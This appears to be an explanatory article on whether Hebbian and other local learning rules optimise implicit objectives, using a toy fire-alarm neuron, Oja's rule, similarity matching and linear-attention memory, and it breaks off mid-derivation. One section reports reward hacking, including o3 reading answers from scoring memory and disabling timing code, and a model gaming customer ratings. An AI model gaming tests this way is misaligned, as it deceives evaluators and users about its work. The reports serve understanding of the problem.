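# Hidden objectives in Hebbian and other non-gradient learning rules, and whether they can be gamed

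## Learning rules, objectives and gaming

A neural network consists of simple units and the connections between them. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit's activity affects the next. A learning rule is the formula that changes those weights with experience. Most modern AI relies on rules that use a loss, a number designers define to measure how badly the network is doing. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. An older family of rules, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, has no loss. All a Hebbian rule does is strengthen a connection when the units at its two ends are active together.

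The difference matters to people who worry about AI because much of that worry concerns scores. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, starts from the fact that machine learning reinforces whatever does well on certain measures. Most of those measures only stand in for something people care about, as user ratings stand in for helpful conversation. Whether the same worry applies to a system that learns without any score depends on what "having an objective" means, and a network with one unit is enough to show that the phrase has several meanings.

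### One neuron, two learning rules

Take a single unit with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, two weights, w₁ and w₂, and one output:

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Say it is a crude fire alarm. The first input is a smoke reading, the second is a heat reading, and the output is how loudly the alarm sounds. If the weights are 0.2 for smoke and 0.4 for heat, a smoke reading of 1 and a heat reading of 0.5 give an output of 0.4.

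Now suppose the building is on fire and the designers want an output of 1. They write a loss, L = ½(y − t)², where t is the target. At the moment it stands at 0.18. The gradient of this loss is a list of slopes, one for each weight, giving how fast the loss rises as that weight alone rises. Here the slope for each weight is (y − t) times its input: −0.6 for smoke and −0.3 for heat. Gradient descent moves every weight a little way against its slope, because no other step of the same length lowers the loss as fast. With a step size η of 0.1 the weights become 0.26 and 0.43, the output rises to 0.475, and the loss drops to about 0.138. After enough repetitions the output settles at 1. As a formula, the change in each weight is

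Δwᵢ = η (t − y) xᵢ

or error times input, which textbooks call the delta rule.

Hebb's idea came from the brain. In a 1949 book, *The Organization of Behavior*, he proposed that when one nerve cell repeatedly helps to fire another, some growth process makes it better at doing so. Baldi and Sadowski (2015), in *A Theory of Local Learning*, point out that the book doesn't contain a single equation. Later theorists supplied them, and the plainest is

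Δwᵢ = η y xᵢ

or output times input. In the fire alarm, one such update takes the weights to 0.24 and 0.42 and the output to 0.45. Show the unit the same readings again and again, and each repetition multiplies the output by 1.125. It passes 1 at the eighth repetition and 4 at the twentieth, and nothing in the formula ever stops it. (Variants such as Oja's rule add a term that keeps the weights in bounds.) An anti-Hebbian rule is the same formula with a minus sign.

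Both updates are local, meaning that each connection changes using only signals available there. In *Desiderata for normative models of synaptic plasticity*, a review of theories of learning in the brain, Bredenberg and Savin (2023) call locality a slippery concept because nobody has a full list of the signals that a synapse (the biological connection between two neurons) can use. The activity at each end and the current weight are safe to include. The error t − y also counts if the target reaches the unit, so a local rule can still have a teacher. Baldi and Sadowski complain that loose use of the term "Hebbian learning" conflates two ideas, that learning is local and that it depends on correlated activity.

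Gradient descent usually stops being local when the network gets deeper. If the alarm's output y passes through one more connection, of weight v, to a final output z = vy, the slope for the smoke weight becomes (z − t) · v · x₁, which depends on the weight of a different connection. Backpropagation, the standard training method, solves this by carrying error information backwards through the whole network. A brain has no obvious way to do that exactly, and some machines are also poorly suited to it. *NeuroTrain* (2026), a survey of local learning rules, explains that these rules appeal to engineers because neuromorphic chips, which imitate the brain by keeping memory and processing in the same place, have little support for the global coordination that backpropagation needs. Local rules are still an option for such hardware, so what they optimise isn't a purely historical question.

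### Three things an objective can be

A system can "have an objective" in three senses. It can have an explicit objective, meaning a loss, reward or fitness score that its designers wrote down and that training uses. It can have an implicit objective, a quantity that the learning rule steadily improves although nobody wrote it into the rule. Or it can have a pursued goal, an outcome that the trained system itself represents and selects actions to bring about. Having one of these does not imply having another, though they are very easy to confuse.

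An explicit objective doesn't guarantee improvement. Suppose the alarm's designers use the same loss as before and send the error to both connections, but the heat connection's update has the wrong sign. The output then moves by η(t − y)(x₁² − x₂²) at each step. With smoke at 1 and heat at 0.5, the correct update outweighs the wrong one, so the loss still falls, but more slowly. With the readings swapped, the loss rises from 0.125 to 0.144 at the first step and keeps rising.

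In *Curl Descent*, Ninou, Kadmon and Cayco-Gajic (2025) note that identical local signals in the brain can produce opposite changes at different synapses. They trained artificial networks to copy a "teacher" network and flipped the sign of the update for some of the neurons. Learning changed little when they flipped the sign for a few neurons, but in some architectures, flipping it for many made the weights move chaotically and destroyed performance.

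Having an implicit objective also doesn't mean pursuing a goal. The plain Hebbian update implicitly maximizes half the squared output, ½y², because the slope of ½y² for each weight is y times the input, which is the Hebbian change before scaling by η. Hebbian learning in the alarm therefore increases ½y², from 0.08 to about 0.101 in the first step, though nobody specified that quantity as an objective. But it would be odd to say that the alarm is trying to be loud, because the unit has no representation of its own loudness and no alternative actions to choose between. If we fix its weights and move it to a cold room with clean air, its output drops to almost nothing, and no process inside the unit pushes it back up.

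It isn't clear that ½y² is *the* implicit objective, because the same updates also raise y⁴, the absolute size of y, and anything else that grows with it. Bredenberg and Savin point out more generally that an update which improves one objective improves infinitely many others. Picking one of them, they write, "reflects the predilections of the theorist, not the system". They prefer to speak of families of objectives.

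One can test whether a rule belongs to such a family by multiplying each weight's change by the slope of the candidate loss for that weight and adding up the products. If the total is negative, small enough steps lower that loss. The Hebbian alarm passes this test for the designers' fire loss at the start, with a total of −0.03, only because the output is too low and Hebbian learning raises it. Once the output exceeds 1, the total turns positive and every further update makes the loss worse. A rule can thus improve a score for a while by accident, so inferring an objective from a short stretch of learning can mislead.

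Knowing the score used to train a large language model isn't enough to tell which goal the model pursues. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) measures reward-seeking by how far a model forms a picture of whatever is grading it and adjusts its behaviour to suit what it thinks that grader prefers. A model that follows its developer's intentions will typically behave the same way as long as the grader and developer agree. To tell the two models apart, the researchers change a model's beliefs so that it thinks the grader and the developer want different things, then see which one its behaviour tracks.

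### Proxies and how they fail

A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for what someone really wants. The designers of the fire alarm want people to get out of burning buildings, but what they can measure is how well the output matches a set of recorded fires. Goodhart's law concerns this gap. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. The popular version is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of schools that teach to the test, so that scores stop reflecting how well students are educated.

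Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms that the slogan lumps together.

- **Regressional.** The proxy equals the goal plus some noise, so choosing high scorers means partly choosing lucky ones. If goal and noise both follow bell curves around zero with the same spread, a candidate who scores 10 has an expected true value of 5. No imperfect measure escapes this.
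- **Extremal.** Pushing the proxy to unusual values leads into territory where its old relation to the goal no longer holds.
- **Causal.** Someone acts on the measure without acting on the goal, like a teacher who simply changes the grades.
- **Adversarial.** Another agent, with aims of its own, exploits the measure. The standard story, possibly apocryphal, has people in colonial India breeding cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

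Only the adversarial mechanism requires a second party with goals. The regressional and extremal mechanisms need only a process that favours states that score well. Manheim and Garrabrant add that the damage depends on how strongly the proxy is optimised. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the extremal mechanism in language models. Early in training, high scores go along with real quality, but strong optimisation then pushes the model towards kinds of output that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where superficial features dominate the score.

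Gaming usually means improving a proxy in ways that fail or harm the aim behind it. AI researchers mostly call this "reward hacking" or "specification gaming". In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) count an action as gaming if the developers or users did not intend it and it scores highly on an evaluation function. This definition does not involve gradients, or even learning. In one of their tests, a model working in customer service is told to send every customer a link for rating its work. A model that games the rating sends the link less often to angry customers. There is also a stricter, mathematical definition of a hackable proxy.

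OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that, starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models began to use goblins and gremlins often in their metaphors. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward signal meant to encourage a playful "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, this signal tended to score answers with those words higher than answers to the same problem without them. The Nerdy setting accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of their mentions of goblins. The habit also spread to responses outside that setting, where the reward had never applied, and OpenAI found many creature words in the model-written text it used to train later models. OpenAI's explanation doesn't depend on any model having pursued goblins or reward as a goal.

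Other cases look more deliberate. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes a test in which OpenAI's model o3 was asked to write a fast program. The model instead wrote code that found the correct answer in the scoring software's memory, returned it, and disabled part of the timing. METR then asked o3 ten times whether this plan followed the user's intention, and it answered no every time. METR notes that o3 received no reward for its scores on these tests. The most likely explanation is that training had rewarded similar cheating and the behaviour carried over to the tests.

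Reinforcement learning, in which rewards for a system's outputs drive the changes to its weights, is involved in both cases, but Rogero argues that it isn't necessary for gaming. His example is models that learned to detect pneumonia from labelled chest scans. They learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, since some hospitals had more pneumonia than others, and did much worse on unfamiliar scans. Calling that gaming stretches the word a little, but it fits the broad definition because the score went up for a reason unrelated to diagnosis.

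The Hebbian alarm is harder to classify. In a restaurant kitchen, where cooking smoke is common, its response to that smoke grows day after day. If the owner judges alarms by how strongly they respond, this one will seem to improve constantly while it becomes useless. Response strength is then a proxy that has diverged from the owner's aim. But the owner's judgement never affects the weights, which would have grown in the same way if the owner had valued silence. This could be gaming, or response strength could just be a bad measure that happened to rise.

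So there are two questions to answer. Does a learning rule without a written loss optimise something? And if it does, can that something be gamed? Three views compete:

- Such rules optimise something after all; Shoji, Suzuki and Kozachkov (2024), in *Is All Learning (Natural) Gradient Descent?*, argue that a wide class of rules that improve a score amount to a generalised form of gradient descent.
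- Some rules optimise nothing; Ninou and colleagues show that mixing signs can produce learning that follows no function's gradient.
- Gaming comes from selection on a proxy, whether or not anyone wrote a loss; John and colleagues find the same pressure in brains, markets and ecosystems.

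## How Hebbian rules turn out to optimise something

So far the fire alarm has learned from one repeated pair of readings. Real inputs vary, and what a Hebbian rule optimises depends on how they vary. Suppose the alarm now measures smoke and heat as deviations from their usual levels, so a reading can be negative. Three times out of four, smoke reads 2 or −2 and heat reads 0. The rest of the time, heat reads 2 or −2 and smoke reads 0. Positive and negative readings are equally common.

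Statisticians summarise such data in a covariance matrix, C. Its diagonal holds the average square of each reading, which is 3 for smoke and 1 for heat. Its other entries hold the average product of the two readings, which is 0 because one reading is 0 each time. The shorthand for this matrix is diag(3, 1). If w is the list of the two weights, the output has variance wᵀCw, which here is 3w₁² + w₂². With w = (0.6, 0.8), the variance is 1.72.

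### Plain Hebb grows without limit

The plain Hebbian update is ηyx. Average it over the inputs, take small steps, and the weights move at the rate

dw/dt = Cw

This is the gradient of ½wᵀCw, so plain Hebbian learning performs steepest ascent on half the output variance. Starting from (0.6, 0.8), the smoke weight grows as 0.6e³ᵗ and the heat weight as 0.8eᵗ, again without limit. By t = 1 they are about 12.05 and 2.17, and the variance has risen from 1.72 to about 440.

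The direction of the weights is more interesting than their size. Over the same period, the ratio of heat weight to smoke weight falls from 1.33 to 0.18. The unit responds increasingly to smoke because smoke is the reading that varies most. Plain Hebbian learning therefore picks up some structure in the data, but its weights explode in the process.

### Oja's rule keeps the direction and fixes the length

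The best-known repair comes from Oja (1982), in *A Simplified Neuron Model as a Principal Component Analyzer*. The rule is

Δw = η(yx − y²w)

The first term is the plain Hebbian update. The second shrinks every weight in proportion to its size and to the square of the output. *Normative framework for deriving neural networks with multi-compartmental neurons and non-Hebbian plasticity* (Lipshutz, Bahroun and colleagues, 2023) describes this term as a form of homeostatic plasticity, meaning that it keeps the weights from diverging. The rule is still local, since each connection needs only its own input, the output and its own weight.

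Averaged over the inputs, the motion is

dw/dt = Cw − (wᵀCw)w

When the weights are (0.6, 0.8), the Hebbian part Cw is (1.8, 0.8) and the decay part is 1.72 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.032, 1.376). Subtracting gives (0.768, −0.576), so the smoke weight rises and the heat weight falls. This change is at right angles to the weights (0.6 × 0.768 − 0.8 × 0.576 = 0), so their length stays at 1. For weights of any other length, the squared length changes at the rate 2(wᵀCw)(1 − |w|²), so short weights grow and long ones shrink until the length is 1.

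With the length fixed, the variance can rise only if the weights change direction. It climbs from 1.72 to about 2.94 at t = 1 and 2.999 at t = 2, and approaches 3 as the weights approach (1, 0). The weights turn just as they did before, because the decay term always points along them and so can change only their length. At t = 1, the ratio of heat weight to smoke weight is 0.18 under both rules.

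All of this describes the average motion, but single updates vary around it. At (0.6, 0.8), a smoke reading of 2 or −2 moves the weights by η(1.536, −1.152), which is twice the average motion. A heat reading of 2 or −2, which accounts for one in four updates, moves them by the same amount in the opposite, wrong direction. The unit learns to follow smoke only because smoke readings come three times as often.

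The rule never reaches the maximum variance if the smoke weight starts at exactly zero. The smoke weight then stays zero, and the weights settle at (0, 1), where the variance is only 1. This point is unstable, so even the smallest change in the smoke weight sends the weights towards (1, 0) or (−1, 0).

The final direction is the principal component of the data, the direction in which they vary most. Principal component analysis is a standard way to compress data, and the best single number to keep about each reading is its position along that direction. Someone who receives only the alarm's output y can guess the original readings as yw. For weights of length 1, the average squared error of that guess is the total input variance minus the output variance, so it falls from 4 − 1.72 = 2.28 to 4 − 3 = 1. Lipshutz and colleagues note that Oja's rule can also be derived as gradient descent on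 this reconstruction error, using one input at a time.

### The implicit objective of Oja's rule

The average motion of Oja's rule is not the ordinary gradient of any function, even when output variance rises and reconstruction error falls. If it were, the effect of w₂ on the motion of w₁ would equal the effect of w₁ on the motion of w₂, because both would be the same second derivative taken in a different order. At (0.6, 0.8), the first effect is −0.96 and the second is −2.88, so the table of such effects (the Jacobian) isn't symmetric.

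It is very nearly one, though. Consider the function

L(w) = ½|w|² − ½ ln(wᵀCw)

Its gradient is

∇L = w − Cw/(wᵀCw)

Multiplying ∇L by −(wᵀCw) gives Cw − (wᵀCw)w, which is Oja's rule. In the example, ∇L is about (−0.447, 0.335), and multiplying it by −1.72 gives (0.768, −0.576), as before.

So the weights follow the same path as ordinary gradient descent on L, but at a speed scaled by the output variance, wᵀCw. Because this scaling varies with the weights, the motion fails the symmetry test. L still never increases when wᵀCw is positive, because it changes at the rate −(wᵀCw)|∇L|². The one exception is a unit whose output is zero for every input, where the logarithm in L is undefined.

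If we write the weights as a length r and a direction, L splits into two parts. The first, ½r² − ln r, depends only on the length and is lowest at r = 1. The second is minus half the logarithm of the variance that weights of length 1 would produce in that direction, and it is lowest in the direction where the data vary most. The rule itself contains no logarithm and no target length. Moving the weights from (0.6, 0.8) to (1, 0) lowers L from 0.229 to −0.049.

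Sixteen years after Oja's paper, Miao and Hua (1998), in *Fast subspace tracking and neural network learning by a novel information criterion*, proposed an explicit objective for networks with several output units. With a single output unit, it is the same as L, the quantity implicit in Oja's algorithm, apart from constants and the choice of sign. They found that the objective reaches its best value only when the weights span the principal subspace, the space of the directions in which the data vary most, and that every other resting point is unstable. With several neurons, the logarithm of a variance becomes the logarithm of a determinant, and *Information Geometry of Gradient Flows* (Yoshizawa, 2026) builds a general geometric account of principal-component rules around that function.

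### Other candidates, including one that fails

L is not the only function that falls under Oja's rule. Yoshizawa, Helmke and Starkov (2001), in *Convergence Analysis for Principal Component Flows*, used a different one, which for a single neuron is

Q(w) = ¼(wᵀCw)² − ½wᵀC²w

They proved that Oja's rule is exactly steepest descent on their function if step length is measured differently. The steepest direction gives the most descent for a step of a given length, so it depends on how length is defined. Under the ordinary definition, a small change in the smoke weight counts as much as the same change in the heat weight. In the alarm example, their definition makes the squared length of a step equal to the squared change in the heat weight plus three times the squared change in the smoke weight. Such a definition of length is called a Riemannian metric. Changing the metric can change which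 downhill direction is steepest, but it never makes an uphill direction downhill.

This settled a small dispute. In 1991 Baldi and Hornik had claimed that Oja's rule is not a gradient flow. Yoshizawa and colleagues replied that the contradiction is only apparent, because Baldi and Hornik had considered only the ordinary ruler, and Manton, Helmke and Mareels (2005), in *A dual purpose principal and minor component flow*, make the same point. Wyatt and Elfadel (1995), in *Time-Domain Solutions of Oja's Equations*, had already shown that a linear change of coordinates turns Oja's equations into a gradient system. For the alarm, it is enough to rescale the smoke weight by √3. The unequal effects of −0.96 and −2.88 then both become −1.66, and the symmetry test succeeds. (Shoji and colleagues' theorem extends this change of ruler to a much wider class of rules.)

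A third candidate is simpler than L or Q, and it is wrong. Ran (2026), in *Endogenous Regime Switching Driven by Scalar-Irreducible Learning Dynamics*, uses −½wᵀCw, minus half the output variance, as a Lyapunov function for Oja's rule (a quantity that never rises as the system runs). The paper places no limit on the length of the weights. Here are the three candidates at a few settings of the alarm's weights:

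| Weights (smoke, heat) | L | Q | −½wᵀCw |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.229 | −1.200 | −0.860 |
| (1, 0) | −0.049 | −2.250 | −1.500 |
| (0, 1) | 0.500 | −0.250 | −0.500 |
| (0.3, 0) | 0.700 | −0.387 | −0.135 |
| (2, 0) | 0.758 | 18.000 | −6.000 |

From (2, 0), Oja's rule shrinks the weights to (1, 0). L and Q both fall, but −½wᵀCw rises from −6 to −1.5. Ran's formula for its rate of change is −wᵀC²w + (wᵀCw)², which at (2, 0) gives −36 + 144 = +108. So −½wᵀCw never rises while the weight vector's length is at most 1, but it can rise when the vector is longer. Ran's wider point about Oja's rule still holds, because L does what −½wᵀCw was supposed to do. The mistake is easy to make because networks usually start with small weights, and anyone who watched Oja's rule only from small weights would see the output variance rise every time.

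L and Q give the same endpoint for learning but can rank imperfect networks differently. The pure heat detector (0, 1) is better than the faint smoke detector (0.3, 0) by L, but worse by Q. Both functions decrease along every path that Oja's rule takes, which supports Bredenberg and Savin's preference for families of objectives.

The endpoint of learning doesn't identify the objective either. *An objective function for self-limiting neural plasticity rules* (Echeveste and Gros, 2015) starts with an explicit objective and derives a Hebbian rule from it. The model neuron squashes its summed input u into an output y between 0 and 1, and in one version the objective is the average of (2 + u(1 − 2y))². This is zero when u is about 2.4 or −2.4, so learning pushes the summed input towards one of those two values and the weights can't grow without limit. When the neuron was given 100 inputs, one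 of which varied twice as much as the others, it learned to pick out that input, as it would under Oja's rule, although the objective has no term for variance. On a different task that used images of overlapping bars, the neuron could learn to respond to a single bar even when that bar had never appeared alone.

A small change to a rule can also make its implicit objective vanish. If the sign of Oja's rule is reversed, weights of length exactly 1 turn toward the direction in which the data vary least. But weights even slightly longer than 1 grow without bound, because the reversed rule climbs L, and L has no highest point. Manton and colleagues mention that engineers who reverse the sign have to add a correction to stop this divergence. Manton and colleagues instead defined a new objective that penalises weights of the wrong length, and derived from it a flow that can find either the least-varying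 or the most-varying directions.

The derivation of L also assumes that C is symmetric, as every covariance matrix is. Oja's equation acts as a gradient flow when the matrix is symmetric positive-definite, but engineers also apply it to other matrices. Tsuzuki and Ohki (2025), in *Global Convergence of Oja's Component Flow for General Square Matrices*, established its global convergence properties for general square matrices. Reliable convergence therefore does not show that a rule is descending a gradient.

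### Several neurons and similarity matching

Two Oja neurons that receive the same inputs learn the same principal component, so one is redundant. To find several components, the neurons have to influence each other, and for a long time theorists had only two unsatisfying ways to arrange this. Some derived rules from an objective but ended up with non-local updates. Others proposed local rules, Hebbian from inputs to outputs and anti-Hebbian between outputs, which worked reasonably well, but nobody could say what they optimised.

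Pehlevan, Sengupta and Chklovskii (2017), in *Why do similarity matching objectives lead to Hebbian/anti-Hebbian networks?*, explain how an objective can lead to the local kind. The idea of similarity matching is that inputs which resemble each other should produce outputs which resemble each other. Take any two moments, t and t′. Multiply the inputs at t and t′ entry by entry and add up the products to get their similarity, do the same for the outputs, and square the difference. The objective is the average over all pairs of moments:

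average of (xₜ·xₜ′ − yₜ·yₜ′)²

Suppose the alarm's single output repeats the smoke reading. For two smoke readings, the input and output similarities are equal. For one smoke reading and one heat reading, both similarities are 0. Only two heat readings produce a mismatch, because their input similarity is 4 or −4 while their output similarity is 0. One pair in sixteen is of this kind and contributes 16, so the average mismatch is 1. If the output repeated the heat reading instead, the average mismatch would be 9.

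For a single neuron with fixed weights, expanding the square gives 10 + 4Q, where Q is the cost function of Yoshizawa and colleagues. The two approaches are related because a single Oja neuron also reduces similarity mismatch.

As it stands, the objective is useless to a living network, because it compares every moment with every other and a neuron would have to remember its whole past. Pehlevan and colleagues remove this problem with a substitution, which is easiest to see with one input and one output. Let a be the average of xy and b the average of y². Apart from a constant, the mismatch is then −2a² + b². The squares are what tie different moments together, and there is a way to get rid of them:

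−2a² = the minimum over W of (2W² − 4Wa)

b² = the maximum over M of (2Mb − M²)

The minimum occurs at W = a and the maximum at M = b, as one can check by substituting. Now a and b appear only to the first power. Since they are averages, the whole expression becomes an average of separate terms, one for each moment:

2W² − M² − 4Wxy + 2My²

With many inputs and outputs, W and M become tables of numbers, and the products become yᵢxⱼ for input j and output i, and yᵢyⱼ for outputs i and j. The network must adjust W and its activity y to make this expression small, and adjust M to make it large, which is why the problem is called "min-max".

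The network itself can be read off the formula. For the activity, lowering the expression gives

dy/dt = Wx − My

The inputs reach the outputs through W, so W holds the feedforward connections. The outputs reach one another through −M, so M holds lateral connections, and its minus sign makes them inhibitory when M is positive. Once the activity has settled, a small step down in W and a small step up in M give

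ΔWᵢⱼ ∝ yᵢxⱼ − Wᵢⱼ

ΔMᵢⱼ ∝ yᵢyⱼ − Mᵢⱼ

The feedforward update is Hebbian with a decay term. The lateral update is anti-Hebbian because the connection is −M. When two outputs are active together, M grows as it would under a Hebbian rule, which makes the connection more inhibitory. Both updates are local because each weight appears in the objective multiplied only by the activities of the two units it connects.

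The signs come from expanding the original square. The cross term, which produces the feedforward weights, reduces the mismatch when output similarity tracks input similarity. The squared output similarity, which produces the lateral weights, increases the mismatch when outputs duplicate one another. Without lateral inhibition, the feedforward weights would all align with the direction of greatest variance instead of covering different directions. Pehlevan and colleagues describe this interaction as a game between the two sets of weights.

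A local rule derived from a min-max objective can still oscillate around the solution indefinitely, because the lateral steps raise the objective while the feedforward steps lower it. Whether the weights settle depends on τ, the ratio of the feedforward learning rate to the lateral one. Pehlevan and colleagues proved that the principal subspace is always a stable resting point when τ is at most ½. Larger values may or may not work, depending on the data. They simulated a network with ten inputs and three outputs, on data with variances of 3, 2 and 1 along the three main directions, for which their formula gives a limit of 1.25. When τ was too large, the weights kept oscillating and the error levelled off instead of disappearing, even though the objective was unchanged.

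On the same artificial data, their network reached the principal subspace much faster than two older networks, one of them a version of Oja's for several neurons. They take this as evidence that rules derived from an objective work better than rules somebody guessed. One small dataset isn't enough to show that in general, but the result gives engineers a reason to look for the objective. Lipshutz and colleagues have since extended the method to more complicated neurons and to other tasks, such as finding what two streams of input have in common. They also hope to work backwards, measuring a learning rule in a real brain and predicting what it optimises.

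### Hopfield networks and the energy of activity

Hopfield networks minimise a quantity called energy, but not by learning. People sometimes give them as the classic case of a Hebbian system that minimises something. The physicist John Hopfield described them in 1982 as a model of memory. Each unit is either 1 or −1, and the connections are symmetric. To store a pattern, a Hebbian rule adds sᵢsⱼ, the product of the values of units i and j in that pattern, to the weight of the connection between them. The energy is minus the sum, over all pairs of units, of the connection weight times the two units' values.

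Storing the pattern (1, −1, 1) in a network of three units sets the weight between units 1 and 3 to 1 and the other two weights to −1. If the network then starts in a damaged version of the pattern, (1, 1, 1), its energy is 1. The second unit receives a total input of −2 from the others, so it flips to −1, which restores the pattern and lowers the energy to −3. The weights don't change during this process. In general, when units update one at a time, each flip lowers the energy or leaves it unchanged, and the network ends up in a nearby low point, which is often a stored memory.

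Learning is a different process and has no such guarantee. Suppose the network now stores (1, 1, 1) as a second pattern, which adds 1 to every connection. The energy of the first pattern rises from −3 to −2. Hebbian storage lowers the energy of the pattern being stored, but it does so by changing the energy function, which can raise the energy of patterns learned earlier. If the network stores too many patterns, the low points of the energy function no longer match them.

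The similarity-matching network has both kinds of quantity. Pehlevan and colleagues note that while the weights stay fixed and the activity responds to one input, a particular combination of weights and activity decreases until the activity settles. The min-max objective governs the much slower changes in the weights. A claim that a Hebbian network "minimises energy" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whether the activity or the weights are changing.

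### Hebbian memory inside language models

Hebbian updates also run inside some current language models, during the reading of a text and not only in training. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the standard architecture, the transformer, an attention layer keeps a record of every earlier token, and the record grows with the text. To save memory and time, several newer architectures compress the past into a table of fixed size, S. Each token produces a key k, which works like a label, and a value v, which is the content to store under it. In the simplest version, linear attention, the layer writes to the table by

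S ← S + vkᵀ

and looks up a key by computing Sk. Each entry of the table changes by the product of the signals on its two sides, which is Hebb's rule again.

*It's All Connected* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) argues that nearly all such layers optimise an internal objective as they process their input. For linear attention, the objective is the negative inner product −⟨Sk, v⟩, which is low when the table's output Sk points in the same direction as the stored value v. Its gradient with respect to S is −vkᵀ, so a gradient descent step of size 1 adds vkᵀ to S, which is the Hebbian write.

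The inner product has the same defect as output variance because it too can grow without limit. Suppose the values are single numbers and 5 is stored under the key (1, 0), so looking up (1, 0) returns 5. If the text then assigns 2 to the same key, linear attention adds the two numbers and the lookup returns 7. The inner product with the new value rises from 5 × 2 to 7 × 2, which is an improvement by that measure but an error if the lookup is meant to return the current value, 2.

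The other common choice is the delta rule, the same "error times input" rule from which the fire alarm first learned:

S ← S + β(v − Sk)kᵀ

This is a gradient step on the squared error ½|Sk − v|². With β = 1, the second write replaces 5 with 2. The difference is clearer when keys overlap. If we store 5 under (1, 0) and then 2 under (0.6, 0.8), the lookups return 6.2 and 5 with the Hebbian rule. With the delta rule they return 4.4 and 2, so the new value is exact and the old one has dropped from 5 to 4.4.

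That slip shows how limited the optimisation is. Each write improves recall of the newest pair but may worsen recall of earlier ones. The objective also changes with every token, so no single quantity has to fall over the course of a text. Behrouz and colleagues therefore treat the process as online gradient descent, which takes one step on each of a sequence of losses.

For linear attention, the objective may not explain much. The Hebbian write ignores what the table already contains, and any write with that property is a gradient step on the inner product of the table with the write itself. The delta rule's objective is more informative, because its writes depend on the table's current contents, and most ways of depending on them would fail the symmetry test that Oja's rule failed.

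Many of these layers also shrink the old table before each write, S ← αS + vkᵀ, with α below 1. Behrouz and colleagues interpret this shrinking as a second term in the objective, which keeps the new table close to a scaled-down copy of the old one. The effect resembles the decay in Oja's rule. If the text repeats the same key-value pair with value 5 and α is 0.9, the lookup levels off at 50, whereas in plain linear attention it would keep growing.

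Their survey puts RetNet, Mamba-2 and other gated versions of linear attention in the inner-product group, and DeltaNet and RWKV-7 in the squared-error group. Ordinary transformer attention also belongs in the squared-error group, in a looser sense. It keeps all the key-value pairs and answers a query with an average of the values, giving more weight to those whose keys match the query. This average minimises the weighted sum of squared distances to the values.

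Researchers who identify a layer's implicit objective can replace it with a different one. Squared error is sensitive to outliers, because an error of 10 changes the table ten times as much as an error of 1. Yaad, one of the new designs from Behrouz and colleagues, caps the influence of errors above a threshold. If the threshold is 1, an error of 10 changes the table only as much as an error of 1. In their experiments, Yaad and two related designs did better than transformers and earlier fixed-size memories on some tests of language modelling, commonsense reasoning and recall. The researchers chose the memory's objective first and derived the update from it, so the objective in these designs is explicit.

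The model as a whole has an explicit objective, which is to predict the next token. Ordinary training uses the prediction error to adjust the parts of the network that produce the keys and values. The memory only reduces its error on the pairs it receives, so the delta rule would store them just as accurately even if they were useless for prediction.

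## The claim that every rule that improves something is gradient descent

Yoshizawa and colleagues had to change how they measured a step to make Oja's rule steepest descent. Shoji and colleagues proved in 2024 that any learning rule that lowers some loss in small enough steps is steepest descent on that loss under some way of measuring steps. In the published version, *Effective Learning Rules as Natural Gradient Descent* (2026), Shoji, Suzuki and Kozachkov take this as formal support for the idea that the gradient is fundamental to all learning.

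If this claim is right, the lack of a loss function matters less than it seems to. A Hebbian circuit that gets better at a task would be doing a kind of gradient descent on that task, so worries about gradient descent might apply to it too.

### How to build the ruler

The miswired fire alarm, whose heat connection changes in the wrong direction, makes a good test case. At its original weights and readings, the downhill direction (the negative gradient of the fire loss) is (0.6, 0.3), but the miswired alarm moves along (0.6, −0.3). Dividing both by 0.3 gives rounder numbers:

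d = (2, 1) is the downhill direction

g = (2, −1) is the actual update

(Shoji and colleagues write y for d, but here y is the alarm's output.) The product d·g is 2 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 3. It is positive, so a small step along g lowers the loss.

The aim is to find a symmetric, positive definite matrix M with Mg = d. Positive definite means that aᵀMa, the squared length M assigns to a step a, is positive for every nonzero step. The update is then g = M⁻¹d, which is natural gradient descent. It follows the direction of steepest descent when step length is measured with M.

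The first of M's two pieces is ddᵀ/(d·g). Multiplying it by g gives d(d·g)/(d·g), which is d, as required. But this piece alone isn't a valid measure of length, because it gives zero length to any step at right angles to d.

The second piece is cuuᵀ, where u is at right angles to g and c is any positive number. Multiplying it by g gives zero, so Mg is still d, but it gives a positive length to the steps that had zero length under the first piece. Only steps along g are at right angles to u, and the first piece already gives those a positive length because d·g isn't zero. A network with more weights needs more vectors like u, enough to span every direction at right angles to g.

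For the alarm, we can take u = (1, 2) and c = ⅓. The first piece has rows (4/3, 2/3) and (2/3, 1/3). The second has rows (1/3, 2/3) and (2/3, 4/3). Their sum, M, has rows (5/3, 4/3) and (4/3, 5/3). Multiplying M by (2, −1) does give (2, 1).

Measured with M, a step that raises both weights equally is three times as long as a step of the same ordinary length that raises one weight and lowers the other by the same amount. Under the ordinary ruler, d and g are equally long, and d lowers the loss faster, at a rate of 5 compared with 3 for g. Under M, d is about 3.70 long and g about 1.73. The loss therefore falls by 1.35 per unit of length along d and by 1.73 along g, so the miswired alarm takes the steepest route under M.

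Shoji and colleagues also prove that every valid M has this two-piece form. Some choices of M distort distances more than others, and the condition number κ measures by how much. It is the ratio of M's largest eigenvalue to its smallest, where the eigenvalues are the factors by which M stretches its own special directions. If ψ is the angle between g and d, the smallest κ that any valid M can have is

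κ = (1 + |sin ψ|) / (1 − |sin ψ|)

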